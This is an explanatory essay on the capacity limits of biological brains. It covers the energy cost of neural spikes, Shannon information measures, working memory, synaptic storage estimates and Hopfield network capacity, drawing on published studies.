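# The limits of biological brains in processing information, and what limited resources imply for intelligent behaviour

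## What it means for a brain to have limited capacity

Every brain has limits on how much information it can take in, store, transform and act on. Some of these limits are physical. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its cells signal slowly and unreliably compared with electronics. Other limits appear in behaviour. An adult who hears a string of random digits can usually repeat about seven of them. Neuroscientists and psychologists have been measuring such limits for most of a century, and theorists including the economist Herbert Simon have argued that they explain a good deal about how people think. The word "capacity" complicates both the measurements and the theories because it covers several quantities with different units and, possibly, different causes.

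### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in a brain. Each neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, which signals from other neurons raise or lower. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a roughly millisecond-long electrical pulse, called a spike, down a thin fibre to its synapses, the places where it meets other neurons. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of molecules that drift across a tiny gap and change the voltage of the next cell. Synapses vary in strength, and most neuroscientists think that memories consist largely of those variations.

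Neurons are quieter and synapses less reliable than one might guess. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, which draws on a review by the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, reports that a neuron fires about four spikes per second on average, though 500 would be feasible. A spike arriving at a synapse triggers the release of neurotransmitter only about one time in five.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, its folded outer sheet (*The uniqueness of the human brain*). The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of only four male brains. He calculated that four brains with that much variation support only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on the brains of five older women and counted 61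 to 73 billion. The evidence supports little more than "somewhat under a hundred billion". The number of synapses is even less certain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use 10^14 (a hundred trillion), an order-of-magnitude figure that works out to around a thousand synapses per neuron.

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the power use of the brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, at 15 to 25 watts. This is consistent with the brain using roughly 20% of the body's energy. A body that burns 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, so the brain's share is about 19 watts.

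### Bits, entropy and channel capacity

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) supplied the units for measuring information. Shannon considered how many different messages there could have been, regardless of their meaning. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A toss of a fair coin yields one bit. Two tosses have four possible outcomes and yield two bits, and in general a choice among N equally likely options yields log₂ N bits. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a phone number of ten random digits carries about 33.

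Most possibilities are not equally likely, and entropy takes care of that. It is the average amount of information that an outcome delivers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome. Take a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads is no surprise and carries only 0.15 bits; the rare tails carries 3.3. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.47 bits per toss. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. So the number of bits in a message depends on what the receiver already expects, and to someone who knows the three-digit area code that phone number holds only 23 bits.

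Mutual information measures how many bits one variable tells about another. Suppose there is an even chance that a visitor is at the door, and that the doorbell has bad wiring, so that one time in ten it gives the wrong report (silence with a visitor there, ringing with nobody there). Before listening, the person indoors lacks one bit. Afterwards that person is 90% sure, which leaves the same uncertainty as the biased coin, 0.47 bits. The bell has supplied the difference, 0.53 bits. In symbols,

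I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where X is the visitor, Y is the bell, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the visitor that remains once one knows what the bell did. Neuroscientists put a stimulus in the place of the visitor and a neuron's spikes in the place of the bell. Done this way, Zheng and Meister note, measurements across many species come out at about two bits per spike.

A channel's capacity is the most information it can deliver when its inputs are chosen in the best possible way. Suppose a doorbell gives the wrong signal one time in ten, whether or not a visitor is there. It delivers the most information when a visitor is there half the time, so its capacity is 0.53 bits per use, or 0.53 bits per second if someone checks it every second. If a visitor is there only one time in ten, the bell delivers just 0.21 bits per use, because there is less to find out. Shannon's own example was a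 line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and flips one in a hundred. Its capacity is 919 bits per second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which ten symbols are wrong.

Shannon's main theorem shows that a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, and that no code can do so above it. This is surprising because the obvious way to reduce errors is to repeat the message, and making errors ever rarer that way drives the rate toward zero. However, codes that come near capacity generally need long delays, because the sender has to work on long blocks of message at a time. An animal that must jump immediately cannot wait for the end of a block, so a nervous system may have good reasons to stay below capacity.

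The same mathematics applies to a whole person, provided we specify which differences in behaviour count. In Zheng and Meister's example of a typist, striking a different key is a different action, but striking the same key a millisecond later is noise. They estimate that people's behavioural throughput, the rate at which task-relevant actions select among possible actions, is about ten bits per second. This rate is defined only relative to a task.

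### Four limits and one phone number

A brain has four separate limits: energy (measured in watts), storage (bits), speed (bits per second) and the number of items it can handle at once. A limit "binds" when loosening it would improve the result. When someone copies a phone number, any one of these limits can bind while the other three do not.

Someone who reads a ten-digit number off a poster and walks round the corner to type it may remember only six of the digits. The limit is working memory, the small store that keeps information available for use over seconds. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) puts its usual span at about seven unrelated symbols. Reading the digits takes no great speed, and the number contains only about 33 bits, far less than the brain's hundred trillion synapses can store.

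A listener who hears a recording of fifty digits read quickly, and writes each one down as it arrives, has to hold only one or two in mind. But if the digits come faster than the listener can write, the listener will miss some. A larger working memory would delay this by only a few seconds, because the limit here is speed.

Storage binds a month later, when the poster has gone and the person wants to dial again. Reading, holding and typing all went well the first time, but nothing lasting remains. (Whether the brain lacked room for the number or never laid it down is a separate question, and for 33 bits a lack of room is hard to believe.)

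Lack of energy hardly ever limits a healthy person's thinking from one minute to the next. It can do so in a diabetic whose blood sugar has fallen too far, who may make mistakes with a number that was easy an hour earlier. Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues found that effortful tasks raise the brain's energy consumption by only about 5% over rest, Quanta Magazine reports. Energy probably limits the brain mainly in advance, by restricting how many neurons the body can support and how often they can fire.

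That is one reason people conflate the four. *Less is More* (2025), for example, attributes both the small capacity of working memory and the low firing rates of neurons to the brain's energy constraints. Good evidence supports this explanation for firing rates, but for working memory it is a causal hypothesis that needs its own evidence, because a brain with twice the energy supply could conceivably still fail to hold an eighth digit in mind.

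### Ceilings and costs

A limit can be a fixed maximum, which no effort will raise, or it can be the effort needed to do more, which people can make if the result is worth it. Shannon's capacity is a fixed maximum for a given channel, while the effort of memorising is more like the second kind of limit. In a model of the first kind, an agent maximises its benefit while using no more than a set amount of a resource. In a model of the second kind, it maximises its benefit minus a penalty for whatever it uses. Raising the stakes should improve people's performance if they are economising on effort, but not if they are already at a fixed maximum.

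Copying tasks can show the difference between how much people can hold in working memory and how much they do hold. In *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021) had 24 people in virtual reality copy arrangements of eight objects, carrying one object at a time. People could look back at the model whenever they liked, and the experimenters varied how far they had to turn to see it. Eye tracking showed what they had remembered. Someone who picked up the right object and then looked back before putting it down had remembered its identity but not its place, which counts as one feature. When the model was directly in line with the workspace, people relied on one feature 60% of the time. When they had to turn through 135 degrees, that share fell below 30%, and using two features became most common. Capacity in laboratory tests is around four whole items,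 so people were using much less than they could, and they remembered more when looking back took more effort.

People copying a pattern seem to hold few items in memory because holding more takes effort, rather than because they have reached their capacity. However, experimenters have noted that moving the head and body may disturb what a person is holding in mind, so capacity during natural movement could be lower than the laboratory figure. *Regulating Memory Use* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the working memory capacity of 60 people, then gave them a copying task on a screen. Moving the pattern further away raised the number of items they held in memory per look from 1.4 to 1.6. People with a high measured capacity held no more than the others, and the correlation was within 0.02 of zero. If everyone had been at their limit, those with higher capacity should have held more.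 With 60 people, the experiment could have missed a weak correlation but not a strong one.

People do not necessarily balance looking and memorising in the way that saves the most time. In *The World as an External Memory*, the experimenters delayed each look at the model. People looked less often and memorised more, and ended up slower than if they had accepted the delays and kept looking as often as before.

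Whether a limit is fixed or a trade-off can depend on the time scale. A person can't grow more neurons in an afternoon, but a lineage can evolve more over a million years, though its members will then need more food.

### Hardware and strategy

A measured limit always depends on the method the brain is using, and a better method can change that limit greatly without changing the brain's basic equipment. The classic case is S.F., whom Chase and Ericsson trained to recall random digits read aloud at one per second. He began with a span of seven digits, ordinary for an undergraduate, and reached a best of 82 after 264 sessions over two years.

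S.F. was a long-distance runner who had learned to hear groups of digits as running times. A second runner, D.D., adopted his method and reached a span of 68 digits. But Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019) point out in *Can short-term memory be trained?* that S.F.'s span was still seven when the experimenters gave him letters instead of digits. They conclude that his short-term store had not grown at all, and that he was using long-term memory to get around its limit. Chase and Ericsson preferred to say that working memory itself expands with skill, because experts can reach the right parts of long-term memory so quickly. The two descriptions agree on the facts, and the result with letters makes a general increase in underlying capacity hard to believe.

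People who remember a familiar area code as one item instead of three digits are using a simple form of S.F.'s strategy. A low test score therefore can't by itself establish a limit of the brain. We would also need to know that no other strategy does better, and S.F. took two years to develop his.

### From scarcity to behaviour

Limits shape intelligence, the argument goes, because an agent has scarce resources and must use them well to succeed. Its behaviour will therefore reflect the limits on its resources, and someone who knew those limits could predict much of the behaviour.

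*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) divides human limitations into time, computation and communication. A human life offers less than a million hours of experience, and each person has one brain with fixed computing power. Nobody can copy the contents of that brain into another, so what one person learns about tigers does not automatically reach the next. All vertebrates live under these constraints, but machines need not, since engineers can add processors and copy what one system has learned directly into another.

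Griffiths derives a trait from each shortage. Creatures with little time must learn from few examples, so they need an inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that leads a learner to favour one conclusion over another. Creatures with little computing power benefit from breaking problems into parts. Creatures that cannot copy their minds need language and teaching.

His best illustration is the Rubik's cube. A computer search has shown that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little pattern and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences, and the whole method fits in a short booklet.

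## Energy and noise as limits on neural signals

The brain gets nearly all its energy from glucose in the blood. Its cells burn the glucose to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that powers most of the work in a cell. The brain stores very little fuel, so the blood has to keep delivering it.

Neurons use much of their energy to pump ions across their membranes. A neuron keeps the concentration of sodium low and potassium high inside its membrane, and this imbalance drives its electrical signals. When a signal arrives, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions flow in without being pumped. Pumps then push the sodium back out, using one ATP molecule for every three ions. They also use ATP when the neuron is silent, because its membrane leaks ions.

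### Where the energy goes

Grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses, spends about 70% of its energy on signalling, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). Synaptic transmission takes 49% and spikes only 9%. Keeping neurons at their resting voltage takes another 20%. In white matter, which carries the brain's long-distance connections, signalling takes 18% and maintaining resting voltages takes 58%.

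Those percentages are uncertain. Jamadar and colleagues also quote a budget for rodent grey matter in which spikes use 47% of the energy. Part of the difference may come from measurements showing that a spike lets in only 25% more sodium than the theoretical minimum. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) points out that older budgets therefore overestimated the energy spikes use.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, divided the bill by purpose. They estimated that the human cortex spends 0.1 watts on computation and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, on long-distance communication. (The two don't add up to 20 watts because they count ATP in the cortex, whereas the familiar 20 watts is the glucose available to the whole brain.)

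This ratio depends on what counts as computation, a question the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian discussed in a commentary, *Brain power* (2021). Communication moves information from one site to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation transforms an input into an output. In Levy and Calvert's scheme, a single neuron computes by using its inputs to estimate or predict something, and it expresses the result in the time between one spike and the next. Balasubramanian's example is a cell in the visual cortex that signals a horizontal bar. The energy counted as computation is therefore only what the neuron uses to pump out the ions that its inputs let in. The energy used for spikes, for the resting voltage of axons (the fibres that carry spikes) and for recycling transmitter counts as communication.

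Balasubramanian considers this framework general enough to cover most other views of what neurons do. Still, anyone who treats a whole patch of cortex as the computing unit would count much of the communication between its neurons as computation, which would lower the ratio. He also highlights Levy and Calvert's estimate that 27% of the cortex's power goes to growing synapses, which suggests that over a quarter of the energy needed to run a brain supports continued learning.

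The estimates are rough. An earlier version of the work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put the power used by computation at twice the later figure, and communication at just over 20 times as much as computation.

Even a tenth of a watt is far more than the physical minimum. Levy and Calvert calculated that a neuron's computation is about 10^8 times less efficient than the ideal, which follows from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had already found a gap of that size for the neuron as a whole, but they attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication and predicted that one aspect of computation comes close to the physical limit. Whether the waste lies in computation or communication seems to depend a good deal on how one assigns energy use to each.

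If each spike takes a lot of energy to send, a neuron benefits from gathering a lot of evidence before sending one. More inputs per spike improve its estimate, but each input uses more energy. Levy and Calvert looked for the balance that gives the most bits per joule, and made two predictions of the number of synaptic transmissions needed to fire a neuron, 2,500 and 2,000.

### How many spikes the cortex can afford

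We can work out how often neurons in the cortex can fire from the energy available to the cortex and the energy each spike uses. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) does this for the human cortex.

He started from measured glucose consumption, which implies that the cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Drugs that block the ion pumps cut energy use by about half, so the pumps use about 1.7 × 10^21. Maintaining resting voltages in neurons and in the supporting cells called glia uses 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.

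A spike is expensive because of what it sets off. By Lennie's estimate an average cortical neuron makes 17,500 synapses, far more than the brain-wide average, and half of them respond to any one spike. Reversing all the resulting ion flows takes about 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules. The rest is division:

- 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute is 6.5 × 10^18 a second.
- At 2.2 × 10^9 molecules each, that pays for about 3 × 10^9 spikes a second.
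- Shared among 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons, it comes to 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one spike every six seconds.

Lennie counted ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal. The energy budget allows only one neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any moment, and only if all the others are silent.

The calculation's weak point is that it finds the energy available for spikes by subtracting one large number from another, so a small error in either changes the result a lot. Published estimates of the pumps' share range from 40% to 60%. At 40%, the firing rate that the energy supply can sustain drops to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it rises to 0.30. When Lennie set several quantities at once to values that reduce the energy per spike or increase the energy available, the rate was 0.94.

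All of these are well below the four spikes per second that Quanta Magazine and many others give as the average. At that rate, by Lennie's estimates of the energy spikes use, spikes alone would consume about 10^22 ATP molecules a minute, three times what the whole cortex consumes.

Most of the gap probably comes from how neuroscientists record. An electrode in the cortex detects cells that fire, so silent cells are easy to miss. Lennie thought that most studies heavily over-represented spontaneously active cells, and *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* warns that recordings probably favour large, fast-firing cells. *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG* (2025) estimates that up to 90% of cortical neurons are silent at any moment and that the average rate is 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. If 90% of neurons are silent and the rest fire four times a second, the average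 is 0.4 spikes per second.

The energy needed per spike also depends on the species. Many recordings come from rodents, whose neurons average 1.5 to 4 spikes per second in the studies cited in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. But a human neuron has longer fibres and more synapses than a rat's, and Lennie calculated that each of its spikes uses 3.3 times as much energy. Its energy supply does not seem to be correspondingly larger. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans.

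Newer measurements of sodium entry suggest that spikes may use less energy than Lennie estimated, but this would raise the sustainable firing rate only a little. Sending a spike along the neuron's own fibres accounts for only about 0.9 × 10^9 of the 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules used per spike. Even if that part used no energy, the cortex could sustain an average of only 0.27 spikes per second per neuron. An average between 0.1 and 1 spike per second for the human cortex fits the energy supply and the recordings better than an average of four.

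### Why rare spikes are good value

Energy limits how often neurons can fire. William Levy and Robert Baxter showed in 1996 that it also affects which firing rate is most efficient, even for a neuron that has enough energy to fire faster.

Divide time into short slots. In each slot a neuron fires with probability p or stays silent with probability 1 − p. The information per slot is at most the entropy:

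H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is greatest, at one bit, when p is one half. Now let a silent slot cost 1 unit of energy and a slot with a spike cost r units. The average cost per slot is

E(p) = (1 − p) + rp

A neuron that gets the most bits for its energy maximises H/E. At the maximum the derivative of the ratio is zero, so H′E = HE′, where H′ = log₂((1 − p)/p) and E′ = r − 1. After we write this out and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, what remains is log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

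p = (1 − p)^r

A spike with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, and a silence carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. If a spike uses r times as much energy as a silence, then at the most energy-efficient value of p it also carries r times as much information. That value is one half when spikes and silences use the same energy, about 0.165 when a spike uses ten times as much, and about 0.033 when it uses a hundred times as much. In the last case, a spike carries 4.9 bits and a silence 0.049.

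For r = 100 the trade-off looks like this:

| Chance of a spike per slot | Bits per slot | Energy per slot | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 10.9 | 0.043 |
| 0.033 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.041 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.010 |

At the optimum, the neuron sends a fifth of the information it could send at p = 0.5, using a twelfth of the energy. Any p from 1% to 10% achieves more than 80% of the maximum information per unit of energy, so finding that a few percent of neurons are active would be consistent with the theory but only a weak test of it.

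A value of about 100 for r is realistic. *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development* puts the energy used by a spike at about 100 times that used by the membrane's leak over the same interval. By Lennie's figures, ten spikes in 200 milliseconds use about 140 times as much energy as maintaining the neuron's resting voltage over that time. What counts as fixed energy use is arguable, and *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* includes the energy needed to maintain the resting voltages of glia, since neurons depend on glia. Adding Lennie's figure for one supporting cell per neuron lowers the ratio from 140 to about 100. This changes the best p only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.033.

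The cortex doesn't have enough energy to use even this energy-efficient code everywhere at once. Lennie calculated that if 3% of the neurons in active cortex each sent a strong signal, less than 10% of the cortex could be active. He concluded that the brain has to shift its energy between regions according to the task, and suggested this as a physiological reason for selective attention. He added that the limit applies to the total amount of neural activity and does not by itself restrict a person to one task at a time.

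The derivation assumes that the brain maximises bits per unit of energy, but an animal facing a predator might prefer more bits regardless of the energy used. Experiments on one kind of synapse support the assumption. Where the eye's output cells connect to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, a larger current per spike would transmit more information, but the actual current transmits the most information per unit of energy. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* reports this earlier finding and notes that it concerned an unusually strong relay synapse. The same preference for efficiency would explain why neurons fire far below the rate that transmits the most information. Quanta Magazine puts that rate at about 250 spikes per second, and the rate that transmits the most information per ATP molecule at under ten.

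### Noise

The derivation also assumed that every spike arrives and correctly represents the signal. Real neurons are noisy, and much of the noise starts with ion channels, which are single protein molecules that open and shut at random. The voltage across the membrane affects how likely a channel is to be open but does not determine exactly when it opens.

The randomness averages out when there are enough channels. Suppose each channel in a stretch of membrane has a 10% chance of being open. Among 10,000 channels, about 1,000 will be open, give or take 30, an error of 3%. Among 100 channels, about ten will be open, give or take three, an error of 30%. In general, the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of channels.

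Thin fibres are noisier for two reasons. They have less membrane per unit of length, and so fewer channels over which random fluctuations can average out. They also have a higher electrical resistance, so by Ohm's law the same stray current changes the voltage more. In a thin enough fibre, a few channels opening together by chance could start a spike without any input.

Thinner axons, however, use less energy. The energy needed to send a spike along a bare axon is proportional to the axon's surface area, so halving the diameter halves the energy. Axons within the human cortex average about 0.3 micrometres across. Thicker ones would be more reliable, but they would use more energy and take up more room.

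Synapses also add noise, because many spikes release no transmitter, though how many is uncertain. Quanta Magazine says one spike in five releases transmitter. Lennie assumed one in two, and cited measurements near body temperature in which more than four in five did so when spikes were infrequent. These figures may differ partly because they count different things. One neuron often contacts another at several points, and the connection as a whole fails only if every point does.

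Evolution may have left synapses unreliable because a neuron receives thousands of inputs but spikes only occasionally, so its output can't carry all the information that arrives. Losing some of the input therefore does little harm, and each time a synapse fails to release transmitter, the neuron saves the energy of a response. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, a simulated object-recognition network became more energy-efficient when its synapses released transmitter at random.

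A brain can reduce noise by averaging over more neurons or more time, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent signals. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many signals and roughly four times the energy.

### What hungry mice give up

Experimenters can study how a brain saves energy by limiting an animal's food. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks until they fell to 85% of their normal weight. The mice ate until they were full before each recording, so that any effect would come from the long shortage and not from hunger that day. The experimenters then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

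In the food-restricted mice, the currents that active excitatory synapses let into a neuron were 29% smaller, and so was the ATP needed to reverse them. The neurons still fired as often as those of well-fed mice, because their electrical resistance rose by 22%, which made a given current more effective, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

Both changes also made the neurons more sensitive to noise. Random fluctuations moved the voltage more, and the voltage was already closer to the threshold, so neurons fired more often at stimuli that should not have triggered them. A neuron in the visual cortex typically responds best to edges at one particular angle. In the food-restricted mice, the range of angles that made these neurons fire was 32% broader.

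The loss affected fine distinctions. A statistical decoder using the activity of groups of neurons could tell an outdoor scene from a view of the home cage equally well in both groups of mice, but it did worse with the restricted mice when the scenes came from the same environment. The experimenters also trained mice to swim towards a pattern of stripes at one angle and avoid stripes at another. Restricted mice did as well as the others when the angles differed by 10 degrees and clearly worse at 7.5 degrees. The two groups did not differ significantly at 5 degrees. This behavioural effect is narrow, but it agrees with the neural results.

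The food-restricted mice's blood glucose after a meal was no different from that of the well-fed mice, so their brains were not running out of fuel. Their neurons' tuning seems to have depended instead on leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to how much fat there is. Ten days of extra leptin brought the tuning back to normal, even though the mice were still short of food. The body's energy reserves therefore appear to govern, through leptin, how much energy the cortex uses for precise coding.

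All of those mice were male. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, repeated the main measurements in females and compared them with the earlier data from males:

| Change under food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of ATP use in visual cortex | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
| Sharpness of tuning to angle | −27% | −13% (not significant) |
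| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% (not significant) |

The females kept their fat, and with it their leptin, which may be why their visual cortex changed so little. The experimenters also had to restrict the females' food more severely to get the same 15% weight loss. The study had too few animals to compare the sexes directly and did not rule out a small effect in females, so the effect is better described as much weaker than as absent. The result still limits what we can conclude from the first experiment, because reducing precision is evidently one way for a mammal to cope with scarcity, not an unavoidable consequence of it.

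### Is mental fatigue an energy shortage?

Based on measurements of energy use, using up energy is a poor explanation for why people often describe themselves as mentally drained after a day of hard thinking.

Effortful tasks add only about 5% to the brain's resting energy use, because most of its energy goes on upkeep and on activity unrelated to the task. Jamadar and colleagues put the whole brain's energy use at 17 watts, so 5% is 0.85 watts, and eight hours of concentration would use about 6 extra kilocalories. That is the energy in 1.5 grams of sugar, or 0.3% of a 2,000-kilocalorie diet, and a healthy person who has eaten has that much available.

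A shortage in one hard-working region is harder to rule out, because an average rise of 5% can hide larger local changes. When a task begins, the regions it needs use more glucose, and the regions most active at rest use relatively less. But local energy use and the feeling of effort aren't closely related. Watching a flickering pattern takes little effort, yet Lennie cites measurements in which the visual cortex used about 50% more glucose when people did this than when they were in the dark or had their eyes closed. That is a far larger rise than the average for demanding tasks.

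Zahid Padamsey, who led the mouse experiments, has suggested that fatigue evolved to limit how fast the brain uses energy. He told Quanta Magazine that we tire because our ancestors lived where food was scarce and "we hate exerting energy". If focusing raises the brain's energy use by 5%, 20 days of uninterrupted focus would use an extra day's worth of the brain's energy, which could matter in a famine.

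The mice show that a brain can cut its energy use well before its fuel runs out. However, this happened in the visual cortex in response to weeks of restricted food, so it may not explain why a person loses concentration in the afternoon. The thrift hypothesis also has to explain why so small a saving should produce so strong a feeling, when a short walk uses more energy than a whole day's concentration. Perhaps fatigue keeps the extra energy use small, but the 5% figure alone cannot show whether it does.

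Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026) report in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* that researchers still disagree about whether effort uses up any limited resource. Some of the accounts they review assume no depletion and treat effort as the burden a person feels when tying up a limited capacity to process information. A large reward for the next hour's work would test this too. It should restore much of a tired person's performance if fatigue is such a burden, but not if a resource has run out.

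## How much information a brain can store

A stronger synapse uses more energy, so synapses can't keep getting stronger to store more information. A synapse's storage capacity depends on how finely the brain can set its strength within a limited range. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would store one bit, and one with 16 strengths that the brain could reliably tell apart would store four bits.

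### One synapse

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, sit on spines. These are tiny knobs on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. The volume of a spine's head correlates closely with the strength of its synapse, so neuroscientists can estimate that strength from electron microscope images.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used such images to measure how precisely the brain sets the strength of synapses. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same spikes from the axon, and the dendrite has had the same history. If experience sets strength precisely, the two synapses should be the same size, so any difference in size is a measure of the imprecision.

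The experimenters reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, added data from two other rats, and analysed 17 pairs of spines in which one axon formed both synapses on the same dendrite. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two spines' volumes was 8.3% of their mean. When an axon's two synapses were on different dendrites, it was 39%, and the spines were no more alike in size than spines picked at random.

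To turn 8.3% into bits, they treated each possible strength as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.3% of its mean. They counted neighbouring strengths as distinguishable if an ideal observer would classify a spine correctly 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. Each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one below it. The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest, a range that fits about 26 such sizes. A synapse with 26 distinguishable sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

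That conclusion rests on only 17 pairs from one region of the rat brain. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the 288 spines from the original block into bins and got 24 sizes. Because some sizes were more common than others, the entropy was 4.1 bits, below the 4.59 bits that 24 equally common sizes would give.

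Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used data from a much wider range of mammals and brain regions and got lower estimates of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. For the rat hippocampus, they estimated 2.7 to 2.8 bits.

The main difference is in how the noise was estimated. Karbowski and Urban did not have matched pairs, so they calculated how much a spine's size should fluctuate from the random number of molecules of actin, the protein that gives a spine its shape. If that noise estimate is off by 50%, the bits per spine can change by as much as 40%. Bartol's pairs give a direct measurement of the noise, which I'd normally prefer, but there are few of them. A range of two to five bits per spine is about as precise as the evidence allows.

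Using all 4.7 bits stored in a synapse would take time. Bartol and colleagues calculated that when only one spike in five releases transmitter, a synapse has to average over about 580 spikes to set its size to within 8.3%, which takes nearly ten minutes at one spike per second. A neuron would need about as many spikes to read the strength back that precisely, so it can't use most of those bits in a quick decision.

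### Fifty terabytes, at most

Zheng and Meister multiply 10^14 synapses by 5 bits and get 5 × 10^14 bits, which they round to 50 terabytes. Karbowski and Urban's figures would give 24 to 43 terabytes. The number of synapses is at least as uncertain as the number of bits in each. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* assumes ten times as many synapses, 10^15, and allows one bit for each after a tenfold cut for redundancy, which gives around 100 terabytes.

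These totals rest on the assumption that each synapse can take any strength, regardless of the others. The matched pairs are evidence against this, because two synapses with the same history and the same size together store only one number. Many combinations of strengths also would not produce a working brain.

The calculation also leaves out information that can be stored in the pattern of connections between neurons, which changes as adult brains grow and remove synapses during learning. In the model in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014), rewiring stored far more per synapse than changing the strengths of fixed connections did. If, for illustration, a neuron could reach ten times as many partners as it actually contacts, its choice of partners could store up to 4.7 bits per synapse, as much as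 Bartol's estimate for strength. So 50 terabytes is an upper bound on what synaptic strengths can hold, and including the wiring could perhaps double it. How much of this information a brain could ever retrieve matters more than the total.

### Why a network holds less than its synapses

A memory is spread over many synapses, and each synapse takes part in many memories, so memories interfere with one another. The standard model of this is a network the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It has N neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), with a connection between every pair. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the connection between two neurons if they are in the same state and subtracts 1 if they are not. To recall the pattern, one sets the neurons to a damaged version of it. Each neuron then adds up its inputs, weighted by the connections, and switches on if the total is positive and off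 if it is negative. If the network isn't storing too many patterns, it settles close to the original one.

We can estimate the limit from the input to one neuron that should be on. The pattern being recalled adds about N to that input, all in the right direction. The other p patterns add about pN contributions in random directions, which mostly cancel and leave interference of about √(pN). The signal is therefore about √(N/p) times the interference. When p is 0.138N, that ratio is 2.7, and the interference exceeds the signal in about 0.4% of neurons.

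A few wrong neurons do little harm in a Hopfield network that stores fewer than about 0.138 random patterns per neuron. Above that threshold, each error adds interference that causes more errors, and the network forgets nearly all its patterns at once (*Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks*, 2017). The threshold comes from the mathematics of disordered magnets, and later refinements moved it only from 0.1379 to 0.1382 (Stojnic, 2026, *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*). A network of 1,000 neurons can thus store about 138 random patterns with slight errors. For perfect recall, the limit for N neurons is about N/(2 ln N), or 72 patterns in this network.

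A random pattern over 1,000 neurons contains 1,000 bits, so 138 patterns contain 138,000. The network has 499,500 connections, which makes about 0.28 bits per connection. But after the network has stored all 138 patterns, the strength of each connection is the sum of 138 steps up or down, and recording it takes about 4.6 bits. Recording all the connections would therefore take about 17 times as many bits as the network can recall.

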